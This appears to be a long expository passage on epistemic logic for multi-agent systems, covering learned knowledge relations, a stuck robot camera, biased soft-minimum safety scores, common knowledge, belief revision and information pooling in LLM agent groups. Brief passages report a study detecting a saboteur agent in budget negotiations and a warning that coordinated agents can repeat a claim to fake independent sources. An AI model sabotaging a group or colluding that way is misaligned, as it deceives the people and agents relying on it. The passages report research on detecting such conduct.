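Training needs both "I know" and "I do not know" reports. If no world is accessible, every "I know" report is true because no accessible world contradicts it. If all worlds are accessible, every "I do not know" report is true. When Sulc trained on only one kind of report, the accessibility relation became empty or full.

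One version of the program learns all 4,900 entries of each robot's matrix separately. The other learns only 36 parameters, one weight for each robot and shelf, which measures how strongly a difference on that shelf separates two worlds. The second version identified all four cameras' shelves in each of five training runs and reproduced every report from the 42 worlds not used in training. With lower starting weights, 20 to 30% of runs settled on the wrong shelves, but these runs could be recognized by their higher training loss.

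The first version failed on the unseen worlds because no report constrained their rows, so the entries stayed at their initial value of 0.02. With almost no accessible worlds, the robots appeared to know everything in those worlds. Penalties for breaking the S5 conditions helped, because these conditions spread what the program learns about one world to the others in the same cell. With reports from 10% of the worlds, accuracy on the rest rose from 0.21 to 0.91.

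Simpler methods did about as well at predicting reports on single shelves. A logistic regression classifier reproduced 99% of the unseen reports. A Kripke model was exact when built by hand on the assumption that a robot sees the shelves it claims to know about in every reported world. The learned relation did better on questions absent from the training data, such as whether robot 1 knows that robot 2 knows what is on shelf 3. It answered all of these correctly, while the classifier scored 0.03 to 0.05 lower. The classifier has to combine its answers about single shelves, for instance by treating "knows that A or B" as "knows A or knows B", which is wrong for robot 2 in the example above.

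Sulc and Naddour report a similar result for six language-model agents that negotiate a budget, where one agent is a saboteur. Their full system identified the saboteur in 12 of 15 runs of the hardest scenario, while a language model that read the transcript did so in 3. But one component, which scores whether each statement supports or contradicts the claim that the budget is fair, found the saboteur in 13 runs on its own. The modal part added a readable table of which agents the others could trust, but it did not improve detection.

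### A stuck camera

In another experiment, robot 3's camera always shows shelf 7 as occupied. The shelf is empty in 35 of the 70 worlds, so robot 3 makes 35 false claims to know that it is occupied. It also makes four false claims about shelves it cannot see. When shelves 5, 6 and 8 are occupied and shelf 7 is empty, robot 3 counts four boxes and concludes that shelves 1 to 4 are empty, but the fourth box is on one of them.

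Sulc trained the program on reports from all 70 worlds and then measured how well each relation satisfied the axioms. The score for axiom T is the average of the entries that link a world to itself, so a reflexive relation scores 1. The three robots with working cameras scored 0.96 to 0.98, and robot 3 scored 0.48. Robot 3's true relation would score 0.50, because a world is accessible from itself only when shelf 7 is occupied in it. Robot 3's beliefs still satisfy axioms D, 4 and 5, and therefore KD45. They are consistent because its observations are always compatible with some arrangement of four boxes.

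Robot 3 also scores well on symmetry, but the score is misleading. A relation that is serial, symmetric and Euclidean must be reflexive. By seriality, some v is accessible from u, by symmetry u is accessible from v, and by the Euclidean condition u is then accessible from itself. Robot 3's true relation is serial and Euclidean but not reflexive, so it can't be symmetric. Worlds where shelf 7 is occupied are accessible from worlds where it is empty, but not the reverse. This affects only 304 of the 4,900 ordered pairs of worlds, so the true relation still has an average symmetry score of 0.94.

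High scores for axioms 4 and 5 can be misleading for another reason. Each score is an average over triples of worlds, and a triple counts as satisfying the axiom if its first two links are weak, regardless of the third. Sulc and Naddour found that a relation learned from engine sensor data scored 1.00 on axiom 4 although no triple tested it. In the warehouse study, Sulc counted only triples that test the axiom and compared the scores with those of randomly shuffled matrices.

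A designer who takes it for granted that robots have knowledge might require T during training. The effect depends on how strictly the program enforces it:

| Requirement during training | Robot 3's score for T | Robot 3's reports |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.48 | fitted by a relation that is not reflexive |
| T, exactly | 1 | 39 remain violated, the same number as are false |
| all S5 conditions, as penalties | 0.98 | fit of 0.91 instead of 0.96 |
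| axioms 4 and 5 only, as penalties | 0.49 | none violated |

If the program must keep every world accessible from itself, no relation can make a false "I know" report true. All 39 false reports remain violated, and 35 of them concern shelf 7, which points to the fault. With penalties instead, the program can satisfy axiom T more closely by fitting the reports slightly less well, so it raises the entries that link each world to itself. The score for T then shows only that the penalty worked, and robot 3 looks like a robot with a working camera. The remaining sign of the fault is a drop in fit that one could easily attribute to imperfect training. Sulc therefore recommends imposing only what is known to hold, and leaving T out wherever an agent may merely believe what it claims to know.

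The diagnosis also depends on the training data, which include the actual arrangement of boxes for each report. Anyone with that information could find the stuck camera by comparing robot 3's claims with the shelves. The learned relation explains the fault in logical terms but detects nothing that this comparison would miss. On the footbridge, no robot has a record of the true state to check a's belief against.

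### Belief and knowledge as random processes

The warehouse method needs a finite list of worlds, but a moving robot's position and speed vary continuously, so the possibilities would first have to be divided into a grid. A second 2026 study by the same author replaces the matrix with random processes that generate possible futures. Its main example has five rovers in an arena with a chasm, and rover 3's internal model puts the chasm in the wrong place.

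Each process is a stochastic differential equation, which we can simulate in short time steps of length Δt:

new state = old state + f(old state) Δt + g(old state) √Δt ε.

The function f gives the predictable part of the motion, g gives the size of the random part, and ε is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution at each step. Neural networks represent these functions. There are three processes:

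| Used for | Dynamics | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| possible futures | the true physics | the current state |
| the swarm's knowledge | learned from healthy sensor data | the true state |
| rover 3's belief | rover 3's faulty model | the state rover 3 believes it is in |

To evaluate a formula, the program samples N paths and gives each a score, which is positive if the path satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. These scores measure a margin of safety or danger and are not probabilities, so they can exceed 1. For scores x₁, …, x_N, the program combines the paths with

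soft minimum = −τ log[(e^(−x₁/τ) + … + e^(−x_N/τ)) / N] for □,

soft maximum = τ log[(e^(x₁/τ) + … + e^(x_N/τ)) / N] for ◇.

The designer chooses the temperature τ, which is a positive number. At low temperatures the two results are close to the lowest and highest scores, and at high temperatures both are close to the average. Without randomness all paths from a given state would be the same, so □ and ◇ would always agree.

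Along each path, another soft minimum or maximum combines the scores at different times. If one operator is nested inside another, the program starts a new set of paths from the points the first set reaches. With N paths at each level, a formula with D nested operators requires about N^D paths. For two levels, that is 576 paths if N is 24 and 65,536 if N is 256.

Under this definition, K and B cover a stretch of time. In a Kripke model, K_a ranges over other ways the present might be, and a separate operator describes the future. Here, "the swarm knows that rover 3 is safe" concerns all the states along the swarm's paths, even without □.

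The study tries to separate knowledge from belief by using different starting points for the paths. If a path starts at the true state, the lowest score along it cannot be higher than the score at the true state, so whatever the swarm knows is true. With soft minima, this holds only approximately. Rover 3's paths start somewhere else, so its beliefs can be false. Axiom 4 also holds only approximately. If each operator looks ten seconds ahead, two nested operators look up to twenty seconds ahead, and a path that is safe for ten seconds may fail after fifteen. The study's list of correspondences omits axiom 5.

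### The scores and the threshold

The study looks for states where this formula is true:

B_rover3(□safe) ∧ K_swarm(◇collision).

It counts the first half as true if the belief score is above 0.8 and the second half as true if the collision score is above 0.3. During training, with 24 sample paths, the belief score passed 0.8 within the first few rounds and peaked at 1.04. In the final evaluation, with 256 paths, the belief score was 0.73 and the collision score was 1.25.

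The final belief score of 0.73 is therefore below the threshold, so under the study's rule the formula does not count as true. The score is still clearly positive, so rover 3's model predicts safety, but with a smaller margin than the study requires.

The drop from 1.04 to 0.73 is in the expected direction. The soft minimum has the same form as entropic risk, a measure of financial risk, with the sign reversed. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) show in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* that estimates of this risk from a finite sample are too optimistic on average. The formula takes the logarithm of an average. Because the logarithm is concave, the expected logarithm of a sample average is lower than the logarithm of the true average, and the minus sign turns this into an overestimate of safety.

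Suppose that 1 path in 256 scores −1, the rest score 1, and τ is 0.1. The true soft minimum is about −0.45. A sample of 24 paths contains no failure 91% of the time, and the estimate is then 1, so a typical sample makes a failing system look safe. The average estimate is about 0.85. Even a sample of 256 paths contains no failure 37% of the time. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) shows that, for scores between 0 and 1, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of sampled paths. Once N is large enough for this rule to apply, 256 paths should give about a tenth of the bias of 24.

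The bias probably does not account for the whole drop, since 1.04 is also the highest of many scores during training. The final figures are more reliable for both reasons. Sadana and colleagues propose estimating the bias and correcting for it. They first fit a distribution that allows for rarer and worse outcomes, because the observed data may contain no extreme cases to resample.

The thresholds are also hard to interpret because the soft minimum over time, as defined, is not divided by the length of the period. A path with a constant score c over a period of length S receives the score c − τ log S, where τ is here the temperature for times. Measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds would therefore change the score of the same motion. The number of training runs is also unclear, since it is five in the training plot's caption and one in the plot's title.

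### Soft minima and rare failures

With enough samples, the estimate approaches the true soft minimum, but this can itself be far above the lowest score. Sulc and Naddour use a different version, which adds up the exponential terms without dividing by N. The table compares the two for 256 paths:

| Paths | Lowest score | Averaged, τ = 0.1 | Averaged, τ = 1 | Summed, τ = 0.1 | Summed, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
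| 255 score 1, one scores −1 | −1 | −0.45 | 0.98 | −1.00 | −4.57 |
| all score 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | −4.55 |

At a temperature of 1, the averaged version gives 0.98 even though one of the paths fails, so it would pass the threshold of 0.8 for believing □safe. In general, if a share p of the paths scores −1 and the rest score 1, the averaged soft minimum is negative only if

p > 1 / (1 + e^(1/τ)).

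At a temperature of 1, more than 27% of the paths must fail before the score becomes negative. At 0.1, the limit is about 1 in 22,000. At that temperature, a bridge that fails once in a million crossings would still score about 0.38 for □safe, although □safe is false. The averaged soft minimum thus tests whether failures are rarer than a threshold set by the temperature.

The rover study acknowledges that its score for □ can be higher than the true minimum, and proves its guarantees relative to a measure of risk instead. Another of its experiments shows the effect. The task is to keep a particle inside a ring-shaped vessel:

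| Control of the particle | Score for □safe | Paths that leave the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.075 | 61.7% |
| a simple inward push | 0.148 | 24.2% |
| a process trained to raise the score | 0.456 | 0% |

The scores rank the three correctly, and training on the formula worked well, but even the uncontrolled particle scored positive for being safe on every path.

The summed version is never above the lowest score, so a high score guarantees that every sampled path is safe. However, it can fall below the lowest score by as much as τ log n for n paths or worlds. At a temperature of τ = 1, its score is nearly the same for a system with one failure as for a system with none. Sulc and Naddour therefore recommend lowering the temperature as n grows. To keep the error below 0.1 with 256 paths, τ must be below about 0.018. Sulc had to lower it in the warehouse, where a soft minimum over 70 worlds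 at τ = 0.1 can be 0.42 too low, so even a true "I know" report could not reach a truth value of 1.

For ◇, the summed version has the opposite problem. If 256 paths each score −0.5 for a collision, the summed soft maximum at τ = 0.1 is −0.5 + 0.55 = 0.05, which wrongly indicates that a collision is possible. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) proves a similar result for formulas of the form "φ until ψ", where many tied scores can make a violated formula's score positive. The summed versions are still safer for deciding whether to cross a bridge, because they understate □safe and overstate ◇fail, while the averaged versions do the reverse.

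Taking the exact minimum removes the smoothing error but not the sampling error. If 1 path in 256 fails, you need 766 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If there are few enough states to list, a graph search avoids both errors.

### Whose knowledge the swarm score measures

The collision score of 1.25 is well above its threshold, but whether it shows that the swarm knows a collision is possible depends on what K_swarm represents. K_swarm is not one of the three standard kinds of group knowledge. E_G, D_G and C_G all combine the members' separate relations, whereas the rover study has one process for the whole swarm, based on healthy sensor data. Without a process for each rover, there are no separate relations to intersect or join, and we cannot ask whether a particular rover knows of the danger or what the swarm would know without that rover.

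The process also starts from the true state, which the program can look up in a simulation. Real rovers have to estimate their positions, and their sensors may be unable to rule out many states. K should cover all of these, so starting only from the true state leaves out the rovers' ignorance about the present. If we treated robot b this way at loose-strong, all its paths would start with a loose deck and a strong wind, and b would seem to know ◇fail without any information about the wind.

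The study also reports the collision score as an upper bound, computed with a soft maximum. This score is high if any of the swarm's paths contains a collision, so it matches the ignorance reading of "may fail", on which the group merely cannot rule out a failure. The possibility reading, which K_swarm(◇collision) literally expresses, requires a minimum over all the states that the swarm cannot rule out. At loose-strong, robot b would have a high maximum because of the strong-wind world but a low minimum because of the calm one.

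If the true state is the only starting state, the two readings no longer differ. A high score then means that, according to the swarm's model of the motion, a collision is possible from the true state. This is evidence for ◇collision itself, but it does not show that any rover, or the rovers together, could have found this out.

The experiment does show that rover 3's model and the model based on healthy sensors make conflicting predictions. Across a grid of 50 × 50 starting positions, the conflict is greatest on paths that cross the real chasm. The study also measures the difference between rover 3's predicted future and the true one with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the first set of outcomes to match the second. This distance settled at 0.39. In a follow-up experiment it was 1.53, and a second rover learned to escort rover 3 around the chasm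 without correcting its belief.

To test for distributed knowledge, a program could list the states compatible with each rover's readings, keep the states that appear on every list, and check whether a collision is possible from all of them. Sulc takes a similar approach in an experiment with 17 code reviewers: 16 language models and one automated test. For each reviewer, Sulc's program learns which reports are possible if a proposed change is correct or has a given type of bug. The group then keeps only the hypotheses compatible with all the reports. It accepts the change if only "correct" remains, rejects it if only bugs remain, and otherwise consults a more expensive reviewer.

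Since reviewers make mistakes, this is distributed belief, and it has the same problem that a's belief caused on the footbridge. For half of the changes, at least one reviewer gave a report that its learned relation treats as impossible. When Sulc intersected all the reports, including these, the group decided only 78% of cases correctly. Ignoring any report that would leave no hypothesis raised this to 87%. Accepting every change that passed the automated test was right 94% of the time, and a logistic regression on all the reports reached 98.5%. The main cause of the group's errors was rounding. If a reviewer raised a false alarm on 9% of correct changes, the learned relation rounded this rate to zero, so a single false alarm permanently ruled out "correct".

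## What communication can repair

At loose-strong, b and c together have the information that would stop robot a, but neither can use the other's reading until someone shares it. Ågotnes and Wáng describe the effect of complete sharing with a resolution operator, R_G. The formula R_G φ means that φ is true once the members of G have shared all their information with one another. To evaluate it, we change the knowledge relations and then check φ at the same world:

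- each member of G receives the intersection of all the members' old knowledge rows;
- every agent outside G keeps its old row.

Ågotnes and Wáng compare this to a meeting in a closed room, where outsiders see who attends but do not learn what the members tell each other.

Suppose b and c hold such a meeting at loose-strong. Both then have only loose-strong in their rows, so both know ◇fail. Their rows are now the same at every world, which makes ◇fail common knowledge between them. Robot a's row still contains all four worlds. Robot a knows that b and c have found out whether the bridge can fail, but believes they have found that it cannot. The meeting has turned D_{b,c}(◇fail) into C_{b,c}(◇fail), but B_a(□safe) still holds, so a is no safer than before.

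For any member i of G, Ågotnes and Wáng prove that

R_G K_i φ ↔ D_G R_G φ.

If φ is only about the bridge, sharing information does not change whether φ is true, so we can drop R_G from the right-hand side. After the meeting, each member therefore knows exactly the facts about the bridge that were distributed knowledge in the group before, and these facts are now common knowledge in the group.

Several small meetings can achieve less than one large one, and their order matters:

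| Meetings | a's knowledge row at loose-strong | Does a know ◇fail? |
|---|---|---|
| b with c | all four worlds | no |
| a with b, then b with c | loose-strong, loose-calm | no |
| b with c, then a with b | loose-strong | yes |
| a, b and c together | loose-strong | yes |

In the second row, b has not yet heard about the wind when it meets a.

The resolution operator changes only what agents know. If robot a attends, its knowledge row shrinks to the loose-strong world, but its belief row still contains the two firm worlds. It would then know ◇fail and still believe □safe, which violates the principle that agents believe what they know. Repairing a's belief requires a separate revision rule.

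### Statements that sharing makes false

Let m be the statement "the bridge may fail and a does not know it", written ◇fail ∧ ¬K_a(◇fail). At loose-strong, the group {a, b, c} has distributed knowledge of m, but m becomes false if all three robots share their information. If only b and c meet, m remains true and becomes common knowledge between them.

Announcing m publicly also makes it false. In the logic of public announcements, a truthful announcement removes every world where the announced statement is false. Since m is true only at loose-strong, only that world remains, and a now knows ◇fail. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, calls a statement successful if it always remains true after it is announced and self-refuting if it always becomes false. "The deck is loose" is successful and m is self-refuting.

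A Moore sentence, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, has the form "p is true and I do not know it." Yamada proves that, for a single agent in S5, a statement is impossible to know exactly when it is equivalent to a Moore sentence, and exactly when repeated truthful announcements must eventually make it false. With several agents, unknowable statements are still Moorean in character, but they can also arise from what agents believe about each other.

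An announcement can also be useful when everyone already knows it is true. Suppose b and c may say only whether they know which of the four worlds is actual. Neither robot would know in any of the four, so saying "I don't know" conveys nothing. Now someone announces that the deck is loose or the wind is strong. Both robots already knew this, but now it is common knowledge, and firm-calm is ruled out. If the wind were calm, c could now infer that the deck is loose and would know the actual world. When both robots say they still don't know, b learns that the wind is strong and c learns that the deck is loose.

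This is the muddy children puzzle with two muddy children. In the general version that Halpern and Moses discuss, k children have muddy foreheads and their father announces that at least one child does. He then asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove that they are muddy. They all answer "no" the first k − 1 times, and the muddy children answer "yes" the next time. Without his announcement, they would answer "no" forever. Telling each child separately and in secret would not have helped either.

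### When messages can get lost

A public announcement produces common knowledge because everyone hears it together. Messages over an unreliable channel cannot do this, as Halpern and Moses show with the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camp on separate hills above an enemy. They will win only if they attack together, and neither will attack without being sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

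General A proposes an attack at dawn. If the message arrives, B knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it. If B's acknowledgement arrives, A knows this, but B does not know that the acknowledgement got through. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge about the other's knowledge, and common knowledge requires infinitely many. An argument by induction shows that no number of deliveries is enough:

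1. If no message arrives, B does not know the plan and will not attack.
2. Suppose that k deliveries are not enough but k + 1 are.
3. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
4. The generals only ever attack together, so the receiver must attack even if the last message gets lost.
5. Then k deliveries were enough, which contradicts line 2.

Halpern and Moses also prove that when a group communicates over a channel where any message may get lost, it can gain common knowledge of something only if it would have gained it with no messages delivered. This holds even if every message arrives. So b and c cannot reach the state that R_{b,c} describes by exchanging messages over such a channel. Some common knowledge is still possible. For example, processors that share a clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

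One delivered warning can still save robot a by giving it the information it needs, and b does not have to know that the warning arrived. Common knowledge would matter if b and c had to grip the deck at the same moment to steady it and either would fall if it gripped alone.

Barke and Murali (2026) suggest a weaker requirement for AI agents in *Agents as Software*. Two agents should not commit to a joint plan unless each knows the plan and knows that the other knows it. One message and one acknowledgement can achieve this. However, the agent that sent the acknowledgement does not know whether it arrived, so it cannot be sure that the other agent will commit. The rule would prevent some failed handovers, but it does not guarantee that the agents act together.

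### Exchanging credences

Suppose b and c can state only their credences in a fall. When the deck is loose and the wind is strong, b says "0.04". It would have said "0" if the deck were firm, so c learns that the deck is loose and raises its own credence from 0.04 to 0.4. When c says "0.4", b learns that the wind is strong and raises its credence to 0.4 too.

Aumann's theorem implies that the two credences must be equal once they are common knowledge, but it doesn't show that agents can reach this point. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that two agents can if they have a common prior and each can make only finitely many different observations. The agents take turns stating their credences, updating each time, and eventually reach the same credence.

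The agents may appear to make no progress for some time. Suppose there are nine equally likely worlds, an event happens in worlds 3 and 4, and world 1 is actual. Agent 1 can tell only which of the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the actual world, and agent 2 can tell only which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} does:

| Statement | What the listener can conclude |
|---|---|
| agent 1: "1/3" | the world is not 7, 8 or 9, where agent 1 would have said "0" |
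| agent 2: "1/2" | the world is not 5 or 6, where agent 2 would have said "0" |
| agent 1: "1/3" | the world is not 4, where agent 1 would now have said "1" |
| agent 2: "1/3" | the agents agree |

Agent 2 changes its mind because agent 1 repeats itself. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct an example in which both agents repeat the same conflicting credences for n − 1 steps and agree at step n.

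The agreed credence can differ from the pooled one, as on the altered bridge that can also fail at firm-calm. There b and c each have a credence of 1/2 in ◇fail whatever their sensors show, so exchanging credences changes neither. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare and that, with probability 1, the agents reach the pooled credence in one step. The altered bridge is an exception because it depends on an exact tie. If the prior probability of strong wind were 0.51, b's credence would be 0.51 with a loose deck and 0.49 with a firm one. Robot c could then infer the state of the deck from b's statement, and b could learn about the wind from c's reply of "1".

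Exchanging credences does not help robot a, which is certain that the deck is firm. If b reports a credence of 0.04, a cannot update by conditioning, just as it could not if b reported that the deck was loose.

### Giving up a false belief

The usual theory of how to change one's mind in such cases comes from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who proposed a set of postulates for rational revision in 1985. Three of their eight basic postulates matter most here:

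- Success: after the revision, the agent believes the new information.
- Consistency: the agent's new beliefs do not contradict each other, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- Vacuity: if the new information is compatible with the agent's old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives up nothing.

These postulates concern a single agent. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) generalises them to a Kripke model that represents several agents' beliefs, including their beliefs about each other. The new information always has the form "a now believes φ", where φ is about the world, not anyone's beliefs.

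The first operation, expansion, adds a belief and removes none. It copies the model and, in the copy, deletes agent a's links to worlds where φ is false. It then adds a new actual world, from which a's links lead into the copy and the other agents' links lead into the original. The other agents therefore keep all their beliefs, including their beliefs about a. If agent a privately received c's wind reading, it would believe that the wind is strong, while b would still believe that a had no view about the wind.

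Expansion fails for "the deck is loose". Both worlds in agent a's belief row have a firm deck, so deleting a's links to them would leave the row empty, and agent a would believe everything. A revision has to link agent a to new worlds. The natural choice is loose-strong and loose-calm, after which agent a believes neither □safe nor ◇fail. If agent a then receives c's reading, only loose-strong remains and agent a believes ◇fail.

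The result can change if the readings arrive in the opposite order. Robot a first adds "the wind is strong" to its belief that the deck is firm. When it then learns that the deck is loose, it must give up its belief that the deck is firm, but the three postulates do not determine whether it should also give up its belief about the wind. Under full-meet revision, a simple method, an agent whose beliefs conflict with new information keeps only what follows from that information. Robot a would lose its belief about the wind and would not believe ◇fail. If it were programmed to cross unless it believed ◇fail, it would start to cross.

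A further postulate for repeated revision, called independence, rules this out. Learning only that the deck is loose would not make agent a believe that the wind is calm, so independence requires agent a to keep the earlier wind reading. Thielscher and Son show that their multi-agent version of full-meet revision satisfies all of the generalised basic postulates and all but one of their generalised versions of four postulates that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed for repeated revision. Satisfying the basic postulates therefore does not guarantee that an agent will combine a series of messages sensibly.

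Success also makes revision depend on the sender being right. If b's camera were stuck on "loose" and the deck were firm, a would have to replace a true belief with a false one. A robot that may receive faulty messages must first decide whether to accept them, for example by assuming a limit on how many senders can be wrong.

### Choosing what to send

In *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, Alshammari and Bennis (2026) design agents that send logical formulas instead of raw data. In their example, three cells in a row can each be white or black, which gives eight worlds. Agent 1 sees that cell 1 is white and agent 2 sees that cell 3 is white, so each has four worlds left. Each sends the other a formula stating what it knows about its own cell, which leaves each with two worlds. Alshammari and Bennis call this step "refine" because it only removes worlds.

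Cell 3 then turns black. Agent 2 notices that its observations no longer match its predictions and gathers more evidence. It "revises" its model, which can bring back worlds it had ruled out, and sends agent 1 a formula meaning that agent 2 knows cell 3 is black. To avoid reacting to noise, an agent acts only if its predictions have been wrong by more than a set amount in a minimum number of recent steps. A low minimum lets agents recover quickly after a change, but their new beliefs are more likely to be wrong and to need another revision.

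In this approach, a message is valuable if it reduces the receiver's uncertainty, but uncertainty alone would be a poor guide to what agent a needs to hear. The message "the wind is strong" would reduce a's belief row from two worlds to one, firm-strong, so a would be more certain and still wrong. The message "the deck is loose" would remove a's false belief, but it would replace two worlds with two others and so leave a's uncertainty unchanged. The design partly allows for this, because agents also send messages to report that the environment has changed.

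Alshammari and Bennis use "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably. After cell 3 changes but before agent 2's message, agent 1 still "knows" that the cell is white, so their operator violates axiom T and describes belief. They also assume that every message arrives within one time step, which avoids the coordinated attack problem. In any case, they only want everyone to know about a change, which doesn't require common knowledge.

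### Do people pool what they know?

In 1985, the social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced an experiment that tests whether groups combine their information. In a "hidden profile", every member receives shared facts that favour a wrong option. Each member also receives facts that nobody else has, and these reveal the best option only when the group puts them together. In a comparison condition, every member receives all the facts.

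Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave such a task to people and to language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Four members must choose whether to evacuate to North Hill, East Town or West City. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One member knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has blocked the truck. As with the deck and the wind, the danger at the bridge follows only from combining two facts that different members hold.

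Across three tasks, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% afterwards, and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start, so discussion closed about half of the gap. Earlier experiments found the same pattern. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis, which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on facts only one member had. Groups were also much less likely to find the best option when they had a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts.

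These results count against assuming that a group will soon find out what it distributedly knows. They don't count against the definition of D_G, which does not predict what the members will tell each other. The full-information condition tests another idealisation, logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent with all the pooled information would always choose correctly, but people with that information did so only 60.4% of the time.

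### Groups of language models

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Groups that had to pool their information chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion.

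The scores before discussion are low partly because of how the tasks were selected. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those on which GPT-4.1 agents were right at most 20% of the time with partial information and at least 80% of the time with full information. The selection did not use scores after discussion, so those scores are better evidence of how well the groups communicate.

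To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks:

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| an extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| each agent shares one or two facts and a doubt about the leading option in each of two rounds, then all decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| each agent must state all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

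Stating everything at the start, which is close to what the resolution operator describes, almost eliminated the errors. The models could draw the right conclusion from the pooled facts, but in ordinary discussion they often failed to mention the facts that mattered. Weaker groups tended to agree on an option before those facts came up.

The agents did not know that their information differed, whereas b and c know which sensor the other has. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their accuracy after discussion from 23.3% to 36.7%, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Making one of four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Larger groups also gained less from discussion. Groups of three improved by 35 percentage points and groups of seven by less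 than one. The trend is uneven, since groups of six gained 20 points, and each group size above four had only five tasks.

Babu and colleagues repeated the test in August 2026 with 12 models, including the more recent DeepSeek-v4-Pro. They added a controller that chooses what kind of contribution should come next and which agent should make it. After each message, every agent reports its probabilities for the possible answers. The controller combines these with estimates of how repetitive and informative the last message was. It can then ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or provide new evidence, or call on an agent that has said little.

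To check the controller's choice, the system tries each possible request from the same point in the discussion and compares the results. It replaces the choice if another request would have improved the discussion much more. Babu and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee for this step, but it applies to their own score for the state of the discussion, not to whether the final answer is correct.

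The best controller, which follows fixed rules, reached an average accuracy of 83%, compared with 26% when the agents simply took turns. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, accuracy was 43.1% when the agents took turns and 100% with the controller, so stronger models still pooled information poorly without help. When Babu and colleagues removed one type of request at a time, accuracy fell most when the controller could no longer call on agents who had said little.

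The controller also beat agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them, by 13 percentage points on average. This comparison is less reliable. The controllers' accuracies are all multiples of 1/45, while those of the groups that took turns fit 65 tasks, so the controllers may have faced only 45 of the tasks. The controller's advantage over the groups that took turns would still be large, because even if all their correct answers fell within those 45 tasks, their accuracy there would be only about 38%. But agents with all the facts could, on average, have answered all 45 correctly and still scored 70% on the full set.

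### Whether language models separate belief from knowledge

To apply B_a to a language-model agent, we must decide what counts as its belief. Babu and colleagues use the probabilities the agent reports, without assuming that these follow from its evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, use "belief" for commitments that a system stores, updates and acts on, without claiming that models have beliefs as people do. They also warn that coordinated agents can repeat one claim until it seems to have many independent sources, which would mislead a group just as the copies of a's inspection record would.

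Agents that exchange messages in ordinary language also need to understand the words "believes" and "knows". The KaBLE benchmark, from *Belief in the Machine* (2024), tests this with 13 tasks, each using both true and false statements. In some tasks, a model must confirm what the speaker or a third person believes. Others cover the speaker's knowledge, or what one person knows about another's knowledge.

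If James believes something false, the correct answer to whether he believes it is still "yes", because axiom T does not hold for belief. The false versions are therefore more revealing, since a model that confirmed true beliefs but denied false ones would be treating "believes" as if it meant "knows". The tasks about nested knowledge rely on axiom T, which does hold for knowledge. If James knows that Mary knows p, then p is true. But James can believe that Mary believes p even if p is false and he doesn't believe it himself.

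A high score would show that a model can use the two words correctly, but not that its reported probabilities are consistent, as axiom D requires, or that it reports as knowledge only what is true. The benchmark dates from October 2024, and developers have since replaced the models of that time with much stronger ones, so scores from then are weak evidence about current systems.

The distinction between what an agent believes and what is true matters whenever one agent passes on another's view. Suppose b tells c that a believes the bridge deck is firm. If c takes this as a report about a, c learns that a may be about to cross a bridge that can fail, but if c takes it as a report about the deck, c adopts a's mistake.
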